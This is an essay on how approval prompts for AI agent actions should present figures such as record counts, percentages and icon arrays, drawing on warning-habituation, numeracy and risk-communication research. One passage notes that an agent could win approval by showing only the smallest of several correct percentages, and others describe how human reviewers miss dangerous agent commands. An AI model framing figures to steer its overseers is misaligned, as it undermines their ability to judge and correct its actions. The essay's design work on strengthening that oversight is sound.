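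In visual searches, such as checking X-ray images of luggage for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

Signal detection theory predicts a shift of this kind even in someone who reads every prompt. Take preview B from the first section, which shows the number of open orders and has a d' of 2.12. Suppose that a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a wrongful approval exactly as bad as a needless refusal. If p is the share of proposals that are harmful, the best cutoff is:

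c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

As p falls, c rises, so the reviewer should lean further towards approval:

| Harmful proposals | Best cutoff (c) | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.03 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.16 | 14% | 0.06% |

The unsafe approval rate rises from 14% to 86% across the rows, even though the preview and the reviewer's ability to tell harmful proposals from safe ones stay the same. A wrongful deletion usually does more damage than a needless refusal. If it is 99 times as bad, the best cutoff when 1% of proposals are harmful is the same as the cutoff in the first row. But the employee sees every day that harmful proposals are rare, and she sees the damage from one perhaps once a year, so she may well drift towards the cutoff in the last row.

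The last row resembles Anthropic's result, but a rational shift towards approval can't account for all the misses in Anthropic's test. The swapped commands were clearly dangerous, so they should have been much easier to recognise than a d' of 2.12 implies. With a d' of 4, the same reviewer would still refuse about 80% of harmful commands even if only 1% of all commands were harmful. Most of Anthropic's testers therefore probably didn't read the command properly.

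*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) gives a rough comparison from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands are threats, and the average player missed a third of them, based on over 409,000 decisions across all players. Anthropic's testers met one threat in a whole session and missed it 86% of the time. The prevalence effect predicts more misses when threats are rarer, but the game also differs in other ways. Its players knew they were looking for threats, and some did well by denying too many commands. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

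Many experiments make half of the proposals harmful so that each participant provides plenty of data on both harmful and legitimate ones. Participants learn to expect trouble, so they probably approve a smaller share of harmful proposals than people would in an office where one proposal in 200 is harmful. They may also approve a smaller share of legitimate proposals. A comparison between two previews may still hold if people keep reading both when harmful proposals are rare. But if the better preview works only for people who read it carefully, its advantage could disappear.

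A more realistic experiment would show each person one harmful proposal among many harmless ones, as Anthropic did. This requires many people, because each person gives only one data point on whether harmful proposals are caught. Researchers would need about 530 people per preview design to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%. Comparing two designs would take roughly as many people as Anthropic's whole sample.

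### Whether a changing figure keeps people reading

An ordinary prompt to delete records might look the same every time, but the number in a preview changes. An employee may see 14 records, then 3, then 12,000, and this variety might keep her attention.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid 872 people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. A field in the dialog showed a running count of how many times the person had dismissed it, and "Yes" was the only button that worked. After at least 20 or so repetitions, the field instead told people to press "No" to finish early. Only 14% of those with a plain dialog pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, compared with 15% when the field was highlighted in yellow on black. The rate was between 43% and 73% with designs that delayed the "Yes" button or made people swipe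 across the field or retype it.

The participants had good reason to ignore the running count because it was useless to them, whereas the number of records can affect the employee's decision. On the other hand, most participants missed the switch from a count to an instruction, even though it is much easier to see than the difference between 1,200 and 12,000.

In the field experiment by Vance and colleagues, the changing content of the warnings did matter. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students each downloaded and rated three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many of these apps.

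All the students saw listed permissions that changed from app to app. For one group, the warning otherwise always looked the same, and the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. For the other group, the warning's appearance also changed, sometimes with an animation, and the share fell only to 76%. So the decline was large when only the decisive text changed, and much smaller when the appearance changed too. Some students may have read the warnings and stopped caring, since none of the risky apps did any harm.

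This happened even though more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, and each student saw only about 71 warnings in three weeks. An employee who works with an agent could see that many previews in a day, almost all of them for harmless actions. She will probably stop noticing the figure even if it changes every time, because the sentence around it stays the same. The differences between Chrome's certificate errors suggest that a few people would keep reading, at least if the previews were as infrequent as browser warnings.

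Changing the look of every preview might slow the decline, but the employee would still get used to it, and she would learn nothing about the deletion from the new colours. Pan recommends making dangerous prompts look different from routine ones. For the customer database, the software could use a plain layout for most clean-ups and a different one when the records include open orders. The employee would then see the second layout rarely, and it would indicate a more dangerous deletion.

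Showing fewer prompts should also help. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the running count and added groups who had seen the dialog only a few times before the instruction appeared. With the plain dialog, people who had seen it a few times were about three times as likely to respond to the instruction as those who had seen it many times.

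## Counts, percentages and the reader's numeracy

An employee who notices "12,000 of 40,000 customer records (30%)" still has to understand it. Whether she does depends partly on how the software writes the figure, since the same deletion can appear as a count (12,000), a share (30%) or a rate (30 in 100). It also depends on her numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including proportions and probabilities.

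### Tests of numeracy

Most researchers measure numeracy with a short maths test. The Lipkus scale (Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer, 2001) has 11 questions, such as how many people out of 1,000 will get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. The scale was meant for educated people, but many of them do so well on it that it can't show who is more numerate. In *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012), 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students, got 89% of the answers right.

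Cokely and colleagues therefore developed the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. One describes a forest in which 20% of the mushrooms are red, 50% are brown and 30% are white. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. Test-takers must work out the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red, which is 50%. The same 300 people got only 41% of the answers right on this test. Their scores predicted how well they understood everyday risks, such as those in weather forecasts and medical treatments, about twice as well as their scores on the older tests did.

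Subjective scales instead ask people how good they think they are with numbers and whether they like using them. People find these scales less intimidating than a maths test. According to Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, the scales predict how well people understand numerical information almost as well as maths tests do. But the scales partly measure confidence, and people who are good at maths make better decisions about health and money mainly if they are also confident with numbers.

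### How numeracy changes the use of numbers

In an experiment that Ellen Peters and colleagues published in 2006, people chose one of two bowls to draw a jelly bean from, and a coloured bean would win a prize. One bowl held 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other held 1 out of 10. The labels showed the chances of winning as 9% and 10%. Even so, 33% of the less numerate people chose the bowl with the worse odds, compared with 5% of the more numerate, apparently because it held more winning beans.

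Bonner and colleagues report that less numerate people also overestimate risks more often and are more influenced by their mood and by how a message is worded. "Delete 30% of customer records" and "keep 70% of customer records" describe the same action, but a less numerate employee is more likely than a numerate one to react to them differently. Nearly all of this research is correlational, so it doesn't show that teaching someone maths would change how they respond to a preview.

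Low numeracy is common. In the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which covered 31 countries and economies, almost one in three adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*. That figure includes people who struggled only with reading, so the share with low numeracy is smaller. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18% of adults lacked even the most basic proficiency in all three areas of the survey (literacy, numeracy and problem solving).

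The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024) explains that adults at Level 1 in numeracy can do basic calculations with whole numbers, understand decimals and find a single figure in a table. Such a reader could probably find "12,000" in a preview but might not be able to work out what share of 40,000 it is. People who use agents to manage databases are probably more numerate than the average adult. But some agents pay household bills or book holidays, and their prompts have to work for almost anyone.

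### A risk flag, worked out in two ways

Suppose a classifier checks each action an agent proposes and adds a warning flag to the prompt if the action looks harmful. Of the proposed actions, 1% are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful actions, but also 9% of the harmless ones. It has just flagged the deletion of 12,000 customers. How likely is the deletion to be harmful?

With probabilities, the answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

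P(harmful | flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

With counts, the employee can imagine 1,000 proposed actions. Ten are harmful, and the classifier flags 9 of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 harmless actions. So it flags about 98 actions in total, and 9 of these are harmful, which is again about 9%.

An employee who knows only that the classifier catches 90% of harmful actions might assume that a flagged action is 90% likely to be harmful. The counts make this mistake harder to make because they include the 89 false alarms. They also make the mushroom question easy. Of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of these are poisonous. Of the other 80, 4 are also poisonous, so half of the poisonous mushrooms are red.

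Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made this approach famous in 1995. Their best-known problem is about breast cancer screening and has the same structure as the risk flag. In the version in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Of these, 80 get a positive result, as do 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 7.8%. In their first experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of this type. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used counts.

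Counts of this kind are called natural frequencies, and they work only if they all come from the same group. Writing "1 in 100 actions is harmful, 90 in 100 harmful actions get a flag, and 9 in 100 harmless actions get a flag" wouldn't help much, because each "100" refers to a different group and the reader still has to do the whole calculation. Writing a proportion as a count out of a total (a frequency format) doesn't by itself make an inference easier.

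### How much counts help

In a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems stated in probabilities, and 24% solved them when they were stated in counts, known as natural frequencies (reported in Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*). This is a large improvement, but three quarters of people still failed with counts. Weber and colleagues found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck.

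*Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* reported a later experiment with a similar outcome. Almost nobody found the right answer with percentages, while almost 30% did with natural frequencies. But people rated both versions as equally useful, so a company that asked its employees which preview they preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people evolved to learn from events they had experienced one by one, so the mind handles counts better than probabilities. They compare the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which fails with Roman ones. Supporters of the nested-sets account think counts help only because they show which group is part of which, so any other format that made this clear would work too. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian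 reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, note that the two accounts overlap substantially.

The nested-sets account has practical implications even for previews without probabilities. If a preview says "12,000 records, 120 open orders", a reader might take the open orders for a separate group of records that the agent will also delete. The wording "120 of these records have open orders" makes it clear that the 120 are among the 12,000.

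In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) found that natural frequencies also help when there is more than one piece of evidence. Suppose that a second classifier is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It also flags about 8 of the 9 harmful actions the first one flagged, and about 8 of the 89 harmless ones, so about half of the actions with two flags are harmful. The second flag is weaker evidence if the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as they well might if they come from the same company.

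But the employee shouldn't have to do these calculations. Bonner and colleagues advise designers to do the maths for the reader, and a prompt could say, "About 9 of every 98 actions with this flag turn out to be harmful." That figure depends on how common harmful actions are, which the company may not know. If 1 action in 200 is harmful instead of 1 in 100, the chance that a flagged action is harmful falls from about 9% to about 5%.

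### Readers with technical training

Programmers approve many of the actions agents propose, and they are probably better with numbers than most people. The closest evidence comes from other professions. Fenwick and colleagues report that people with mathematical training can solve these problems accurately even when the numbers are given as probabilities, though that claim rests partly on research they had not yet published. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2015 editorial, describes an experiment in which natural frequencies helped business students more than experienced managers.

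Other professionals still had room to improve. The same editorial describes a study in which a short lesson with diagrams of natural frequencies made probability estimates more coherent among intelligence analysts, whose job is to judge evidence. Doctors generally do much better than the public on numeracy tests, but Bonner and colleagues conclude that a substantial share still lack some of the numerical skills or concepts that medicine requires. Most of the studies of doctors had small samples made up of whoever was available.

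A programmer is unlikely to misunderstand "30%" or struggle with the multiplication needed to interpret a risk flag, but she could still misjudge the flag by forgetting how rare harmful actions are.

### Most previews state known counts

All these experiments concern probabilities, but most impact previews state counts that the software has already established. If the employee approves, the agent will certainly delete 12,000 records, and she can understand that without Bayes' theorem. The improvement from 4% to 24% is therefore no reason to expect "30 in 100 records" to be clearer than "30% of records". The result does apply to risk flags, and perhaps to predictions such as the chance that a restart will disrupt the checkout service.

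The largest recent body of evidence has the same limit. For the Making Numbers Meaningful project, researchers reviewed 316 papers on how to present health probabilities to patients and the public. The editorial *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the project left out studies of professionals and of subjects other than health. The project treats quantities, such as laboratory results, separately from probabilities. The reviews on quantities would be closer to a count of records, but they were still in preparation at the time.

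Some findings on probabilities probably carry over, because they concern how large a number looks to people rather than how well they reason with it. The main ones are about totals, the "1 in X" format and units.

### Totals

Denominator neglect is the tendency to judge a proportion by the number affected and pay too little attention to the total. In a 1997 study by Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. The jelly bean choice in the experiment by Peters and colleagues is another example.

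Later results are mixed. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review in *MDM Policy & Practice*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) discuss five other comparisons of rates with different totals. Four found no difference in how likely the event seemed. The reviewers rate the evidence as insufficient because the findings conflict. Making the total bold or coloured doesn't seem to change how large a probability looks, though the evidence for this is weak.

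If the effect does carry over, an employee might worry more about deleting 12,000 of 4 million customer records than about deleting 900 of 1,000. This would be a mistake with probabilities, where only the ratio matters, but it is partly reasonable with known counts. Deleting 12,000 customers affects 12,000 people, however many other customers the company has. The total helps the employee judge whether the agent has applied the right rule. For example, a clean-up of inactive customers that removes 90% of the table has probably gone wrong.

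Readers can also misunderstand a percentage by assuming the wrong total, so Bonner and colleagues advise stating the group it refers to. They give the example of a patient who hears that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients have such problems, but the patient may think she will have them 30–50% of the time.

A preview can mislead in the same way. The 120 customers with open orders are 1% of the records to be deleted and 0.3% of all customer records. If 480 customers have open orders, the 120 are also 25% of those. All three percentages are correct, and an agent could make approval more likely by showing only the smallest. "0.3% have open orders" would look harmless, but the employee should probably care most about the 25%, because the deletion would affect a quarter of the customers who are waiting for goods.

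### "1 in X"

Writing a chance as "1 in 100 of these records has an open order" tends to make it seem larger than writing it as "1%" or "10 in 1,000" does. Of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, 16 showed this effect, a few of them only under some conditions, and 6 did not. They rate the evidence for it as strong. The evidence that the format also affects what people intend to do is moderate, since it comes from only three findings, one of which showed no effect. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent, and it doesn't seem to be larger in people with low numeracy.

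An older review by Lipkus came to the opposite conclusion. As *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises it, people consider an event less likely when they read "1 in 10" than when the same ratio uses larger numbers. Whether people can compare the formats may matter. Pighin (2023) points out that researchers usually found the "1 in X" effect by showing people one format at a time. An employee also normally sees one approval prompt at a time, so the findings on "1 in X" are probably the better guide.

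The "1 in X" format is also awkward for comparisons, because a larger X means a smaller share. A companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found weak evidence that people identify the larger of two chances more easily from rates such as "10 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000" than from "1 in 100" and "1 in 250".

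A simpler objection to "1 in 100" is that it leaves out a count that is already known. The reader would have to divide 12,000 by 100 to get the 120 customers.

### Units

How large a risk seems can also depend on how the number is written. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a 2021 study, people judged the same risk of death to be smallest as a percentage, larger as a number out of 100, larger still out of 1,000, and largest as "1 in X".

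Software that writes previews can also vary what it counts. If it includes the customers' invoices, for example, 12,000 customers become 43,000 records. It can give the recovery window as seven days or 168 hours, and the larger number may make the window feel longer. A preview should use the unit that matters for the decision, which here is customers, and keep to it. If Monday's preview counts customers and Tuesday's counts records, Tuesday's deletion may look larger even when it is smaller.

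Consistent totals help with comparisons too. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people calculate more accurately with rates that have the same total, such as 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000, than with 1 in 40 and 1 in 20. Suppose that the agent offers two clean-up rules:

| Rule | Records deleted | With open orders | Rate per 1,000 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activity for two years | 12,000 | 120 | 10 |
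| No reply to the last email | 6,000 | 90 | 15 |

The two-year rule affects more customers who are waiting for goods, but the email rule makes more mistakes per record deleted. The employee needs the counts if she wants to do as little damage as possible, and the rates if she wants to know which rule is better at finding inactive customers. She can compare the rates at a glance because both are out of 1,000.

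### Where the reviews and the guidance differ

Bonner and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper as guidance for patient decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. They relied on their own expertise rather than a systematic search. The 2025 reviews used systematic searches and graded the evidence. Evidence is strong if several credible findings mostly agree and at least some are high quality. It is weak if there is only one high-quality finding, or if a few moderate-quality ones partly agree. It is insufficient if there are too few findings or they conflict.

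| Question | 2021 guidance | 2025 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Does "1 in X" make a chance seem larger? | Yes, so avoid it | Yes (strong) |
| Does "10 in 100" seem larger than "10%"? | Sometimes, especially to less numerate people | No (strong) |
| Do equal totals make calculations easier? | Equal totals are easier to compare | Yes (strong) |
| Are small totals, such as 100, easier to remember than large ones? | Yes | Unclear (insufficient) |
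| Which number format do people remember best? | No general answer | Unclear (insufficient) |

One high-quality finding and four moderate-quality ones showed no significant difference in how large a probability seemed when it was given as a percentage or as a rate per 100. But studies can miss small differences, and the reviews cover research only up to 2020, so they don't include the COVID-19 study, which did find a difference. In a preview, the choice between "30%" and "30 in 100" is unlikely to matter much, but "30%" is shorter and can't be mistaken for a count of 30 records.

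Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compared all 35 recommendations in the guidance (which includes a second paper) with the reviews. They found nothing that contradicts a recommendation, but little evidence for several of them. The reviews contain far more evidence on how formats change people's impressions than on how they change behaviour.

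Bonner and colleagues suggest using a total of 1,000 if one of the percentages is below 1%, so that all the figures are whole numbers. A preview could then give 300 and 3 in every 1,000 customer records instead of "30%" and "0.3%". If the actual counts are known, though, it is usually easier to give those.

### Three ways to write the same deletion

The preview for the customer database could give only a count:

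> This action will delete 12,000 customer records.

A count alone makes it easy to miss how much of the database will disappear. An employee who wrongly thinks the company has half a million customers would probably see a routine clean-up when the agent is about to delete nearly a third of the table. She would be unlikely to notice that the agent's deletion rule is too broad.

The preview could instead give only a share:

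> This action will delete 30% of customer records.

When a preview gives only a percentage, readers can easily miss how many customers are affected, because the same percentage could describe a test database with 40 records. Small percentages are more dangerous because they sound negligible. If an agent deletes 12,000 customer records and "1% of the deleted records have open orders", 120 customers are waiting for their goods.

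A count with its total contains both pieces of information:

> This action will delete 12,000 of 40,000 customer records.

The employee has to work out the share herself, and may miss it if she looks only at the 12,000. Adding "(30%)" saves her the division. Bonner and colleagues found no advantage in giving both a frequency and a percentage for a probability. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* warns that too many numbers can overwhelm people, but one short percentage is unlikely to do so. A bigger problem is that a figure that looks complete may discourage her from asking what else the deletion affects. The 12,000 leaves out the 31,000 invoices and includes the 120 open orders without showing them, so the preview needs a separate line for each.

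## Pictures of the scale of an action

A picture can show the 12,000 records and the 40,000 together, so the employee doesn't have to divide one number by the other. Medical leaflets and websites often do this with an icon array, a grid of small symbols in which the affected share has a different colour.

### How an icon array works

A grid of 100 icons can represent the whole customer database if each icon stands for 400 records. Deleting 12,000 records then fills 30 icons, or the first three rows of ten:

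```
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
□ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □
```

The employee can see at a glance that the agent would remove nearly a third of the table. The total is hard to ignore because the records that stay take up most of the picture. Icon arrays should therefore reduce denominator neglect. Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely (2012) add in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* that a picture can help people tell overlapping groups apart, since they can see that the filled icons are part of the grid.

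### Experiments with drugs and screening

In most of the experiments behind this advice, people compare two groups of patients. In one experiment, 1,047 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and Germany read about a fictitious heart drug. In some versions the groups differed in size. For example, 80 of 800 patients without the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of 100 who took it. The drug halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, but anyone who compares only the 80 deaths with the 5 will think it does far more. Half of the participants also saw an icon array for each group.

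Garcia-Retamero and colleagues report how many people misjudged the drug's effect:

| What people saw | Wrong, low numeracy | Wrong, high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with different totals | 74% | 26% |
| Numbers with the same total | 56% | 6% |
| Numbers with different totals, plus icon arrays | 42% | 15% |

The arrays helped both groups, but the more numerate people did better with numbers given out of the same total. A programmer choosing between two clean-up rules may therefore gain more from "10 per 1,000" and "15 per 1,000" than from two arrays.

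*Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) also compared adding pictures with wording the numbers better, in a study of 171 students and older adults in Berlin. Some participants read that aspirin reduces the risk of a stroke or heart attack by 13%, and others that it reduces the risk from 8% to 7%. Half of each group also saw arrays of 1,000 circles. The arrays improved accuracy with both wordings, especially among less numerate people, but they accounted for only 6% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of wording accounted for about 20%. Developers should probably make sure the numbers are clearly worded before they add a picture.

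Pictures may also help people who read a prompt in a foreign language. In an experiment with 96 Polish immigrants to the United Kingdom, icon arrays improved accuracy more when the text was in English than in Polish. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suspect that participants skipped the English description and relied on the picture.

Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2013), in *Communicating health risks with visual aids*, conclude from experiments like these that well-designed pictures often improve understanding and decisions. They reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 systematic review of 36 publications with almost 28,000 participants. Much of the evidence comes from their research group, and many of the tasks were harder than reading a typical preview, which describes only one deletion.

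### What the 2025 reviews conclude

The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews of how people read a single probability are less encouraging. Ancker and colleagues found five results on whether adding a full icon array to a number helps people find or remember it. Two showed improvement, two no difference and one worse recall. Results from eleven comparisons between numbers and various graphics also conflicted, so the reviewers rate the evidence on both questions as insufficient.

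There is strong evidence on how pictures affect how likely an event seems. Ancker and colleagues report that adding a full icon array to "4 in 100" changes neither how likely the event seems nor how much it worries people, but replacing the number with the array makes the event seem less likely. Similarly, in a study by Galesic and colleagues, people rated the seriousness of a cancer risk at 10.3 out of 15 when they saw numbers and 9.1 when they saw only icons, probably because the icons drew their attention to everyone who was unharmed. If the same happens with deletions, showing a grid instead of "12,000 of 40,000" would make the clean-up look less harmful.

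*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, a 2024 study of breast cancer treatment, compared a well-designed block of text with a bar graph and an icon array. It found no evidence of a medium-sized or larger difference in comprehension, though it could have missed a small one. Older experiments may have made pictures look better than they are by comparing them with poorly presented numbers.

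*Too Worried to Judge* gives a more favourable result. Participants rated the probability of disease in two medical scenarios, one about breast cancer and one about hypertension. Their average ratings for the two differed by 1.3 points with icons and by 0.5 points with written frequencies, so the icons made them more sensitive to the difference in probability. They also found the icons easier to understand. But the format had no significant effect on what they recommended. An employee might see more clearly that one deletion is larger than another and still approve both.

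The reviews also report that people calculate more accurately from a bar chart with the numbers printed on it than from the chart or the numbers alone. People remember an array of human figures better than an array of blocks, and the human figures don't make the probability seem any larger. If a preview for the customer database includes an array, it should probably use small figures of people.

### People who struggle with graphs

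Graph literacy is the ability to understand information in graphs. Researchers measure it with a 13-question test on line graphs, bar charts, pie charts and icon arrays. Someone can be poor at maths but good at reading graphs, or the reverse.

Okan and colleagues gave 168 people a version of the heart drug problem and split them by their score on this test. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues report the share who answered correctly:

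| Graph literacy | Numbers only | Numbers and icon arrays |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 64% |
| High | 51% | 87% |

The two groups did about equally well with numbers, but the arrays helped the second group more than twice as much. Numeracy matters too. Garcia-Retamero and Cokely report that pictures raised accuracy from less than 20% to nearly 80% among people with very low numeracy but at least moderate graph literacy. Pictures didn't help people who were weak in both skills, and they confused some of the older adults among them.

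An agent that pays household bills will have some users like this and usually can't tell who they are, so it should keep the numbers in the preview even if it adds a picture. The icon array in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, designed for patients with a blocked artery, had the frequencies written beside the icons and a legend explaining each colour, partly to reduce misinterpretation.

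### Showing only the affected icons

A foreground-only display shows only the people affected, so a 4% chance appears as four coloured icons without the 96 white ones. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that this makes the chance seem larger than either the full array or the number does, although five of the ten comparisons with full displays showed no difference. The chance probably seems larger because readers see four people harmed and have nothing to compare them with.

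Whether a chart shows only the people affected or also those unaffected can change what people are willing to do. In experiments by Stone and colleagues, people offered to pay more for safer tyres when they saw icons only for the drivers who had accidents because of bad tyres. Galesic and colleagues report that when charts also included the drivers without accidents, the risk seemed less serious than it did in numbers. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) also found that people comparing two probabilities reacted more strongly to charts that showed only the number affected.

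The preview's designer can therefore use accurate data to push the employee towards approving or rejecting an action. A security team that wants fewer deletions could show 30 red icons on an empty background. A company that sells agents and wants fewer interruptions could show the same 30 in a grid of 100. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues discuss a similar choice about using misleading ratios. They accept that such ratios might be justified for purposes like persuading people to stop smoking, but want an ethics review first because they distort judgement.

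Thirty red icons would also make a harmless clean-up of 12,000 duplicates look alarming. They would probably lower both the unsafe and legitimate approval rates, as preview A did in the first section. Red icons for open orders would be more useful because they would rarely appear in a harmless clean-up, but the employee could learn the same from the number 120.

It is also unclear how much the effect influences people's decisions. Ancker and colleagues found that foreground-only icons raise the perceived chance but don't make people more worried than a number does. Only three of the formats they reviewed, none of them pictures, have moderate or strong evidence of changing behaviour or intentions. These are "1 in X", anecdotes, and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss.

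### Fitting 12,000 records into a prompt

Most of the medical arrays have 100 or 1,000 icons. A grid with one icon for each of the 40,000 customer records would have six pixels per icon in a dialog of 600 by 400 pixels. Each icon therefore has to stand for many records, which makes the picture more abstract.

In the grid of 100, the 120 records with open orders take up 0.3 of an icon. If the software rounds to the nearest whole icon, they disappear. If it rounds up, the picture shows 400 of these records, more than three times the real number. A grid of 1,000 would show them as three icons among 300 coloured ones, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

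Using more icons can also make an effect seem larger. In the experiment by Galesic and colleagues, people rated the same cancer screening as more helpful when the arrays had 1,000 icons (9.7 out of 15) than when they had 100 (8.9). Previews would be harder to compare if the software used a different grid size for each operation.

Circles or squares of different sizes can represent any number of records, but people tend to underestimate differences in area. In classic experiments on perception, judged area grew roughly in line with the true area raised to the power of 0.7. On that rule, a circle for 12,000 records looks only about five times as large as one for 1,200. People judge the length of a bar more accurately, but then the open orders are too small to see. A logarithmic axis, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, makes them visible but distorts everything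 else. On a chart 600 pixels wide, the bars would have these lengths:

| Records | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All customers (40,000) | 600 pixels | 600 pixels |
| To be deleted (12,000) | 180 pixels | 532 pixels |
| With open orders (120) | 2 pixels | 271 pixels |

The logarithmic axis makes it look as if the agent is deleting nearly the whole table and almost half of the customers have open orders. Research on health risks gives some reason to expect people to misread the axis this way. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance looks larger, and worries people more, when it is shown on a logarithmic line than when it is written as "1 in X". But the lines also showed other risks for comparison, which may have caused some or all of the effect.

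A better solution is to draw the small group separately. If 480 customers have open orders, a second grid can show one icon for each and colour the 120 whose records the agent would delete. The employee would see that the deletion affects a quarter of the customers waiting for goods. But "120 of the 480 customers with open orders" takes up far less space, and the 2025 reviews give little reason to expect the grid to add much to it.

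### Animated and interactive pictures

A designer might want to animate the deletion, with icons vanishing one after another, or let the employee explore the picture herself. In *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) found that only 24 of 181 studies of pictures of health probabilities included any animation or interaction.

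Some of these studies let people experience a probability. In one, participants spun an electronic dial as often as they liked to see which outcome it landed on. In others, they watched a slide show of people with and without a condition, or clicked on squares to find out who had it. None of these methods improved knowledge, recall or risk perception compared with a still picture, and neither did icons that moved around a grid to show randomness. In one of the moving-icon studies, people did worse with the moving icons and preferred the still ones.

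Revealing an array step by step generally didn't improve understanding either, except in one experiment with only 36 students. Asking people to draw the graph themselves also had little benefit, and in one experiment it made them worse at choosing the best treatment. The reviewers suggest that movement may draw attention away from the size of the number.

Attracting attention is sometimes useful in an approval prompt. In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, students kept rejecting more of the risky apps when the warning's appearance varied, sometimes with an animation. An animated border might therefore help the employee notice an unusual preview, but the figures inside it should probably stay still. The health studies also don't cover the kind of interaction that might help her most, such as clicking on "120 open orders" to see which customers they belong to.

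### Pictures of uncertain effects

Pictures of uncertainty are easy to misread. Zacks and Franconeri (2020) give the example of storm maps, which show the region a storm may pass through. The region widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but many viewers think the storm itself is growing. People could similarly mistake a shaded band around a predicted number of records for a larger deletion.

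A quantile dotplot replaces the band with a small number of dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome. Suppose that at 11:50 an agent is about to restart a shop's checkout service, and a sale starts at noon. The software predicts how long the service will be down and draws 20 dots along a line marked in minutes, each representing a 1 in 20 chance. If three dots lie beyond ten minutes, the employee can count them and see a 15% chance that customers won't be able to pay when the sale begins.

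The main experiments used bus arrival times. In 2016, Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates of probabilities varied less with dotplots than with smooth curves. In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions by rewarding people for catching the bus without waiting too long. People who saw plots with 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about five percentage points more than people who saw no information about uncertainty.

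That gain is modest, and participants could learn to use the plots over many similar decisions. Someone who sees a dotplot in an approval prompt twice a year wouldn't have that practice. Dotplots also require a full forecast, which a simulation can provide, but most deletions involve only a plain count of records, with no uncertainty to plot.

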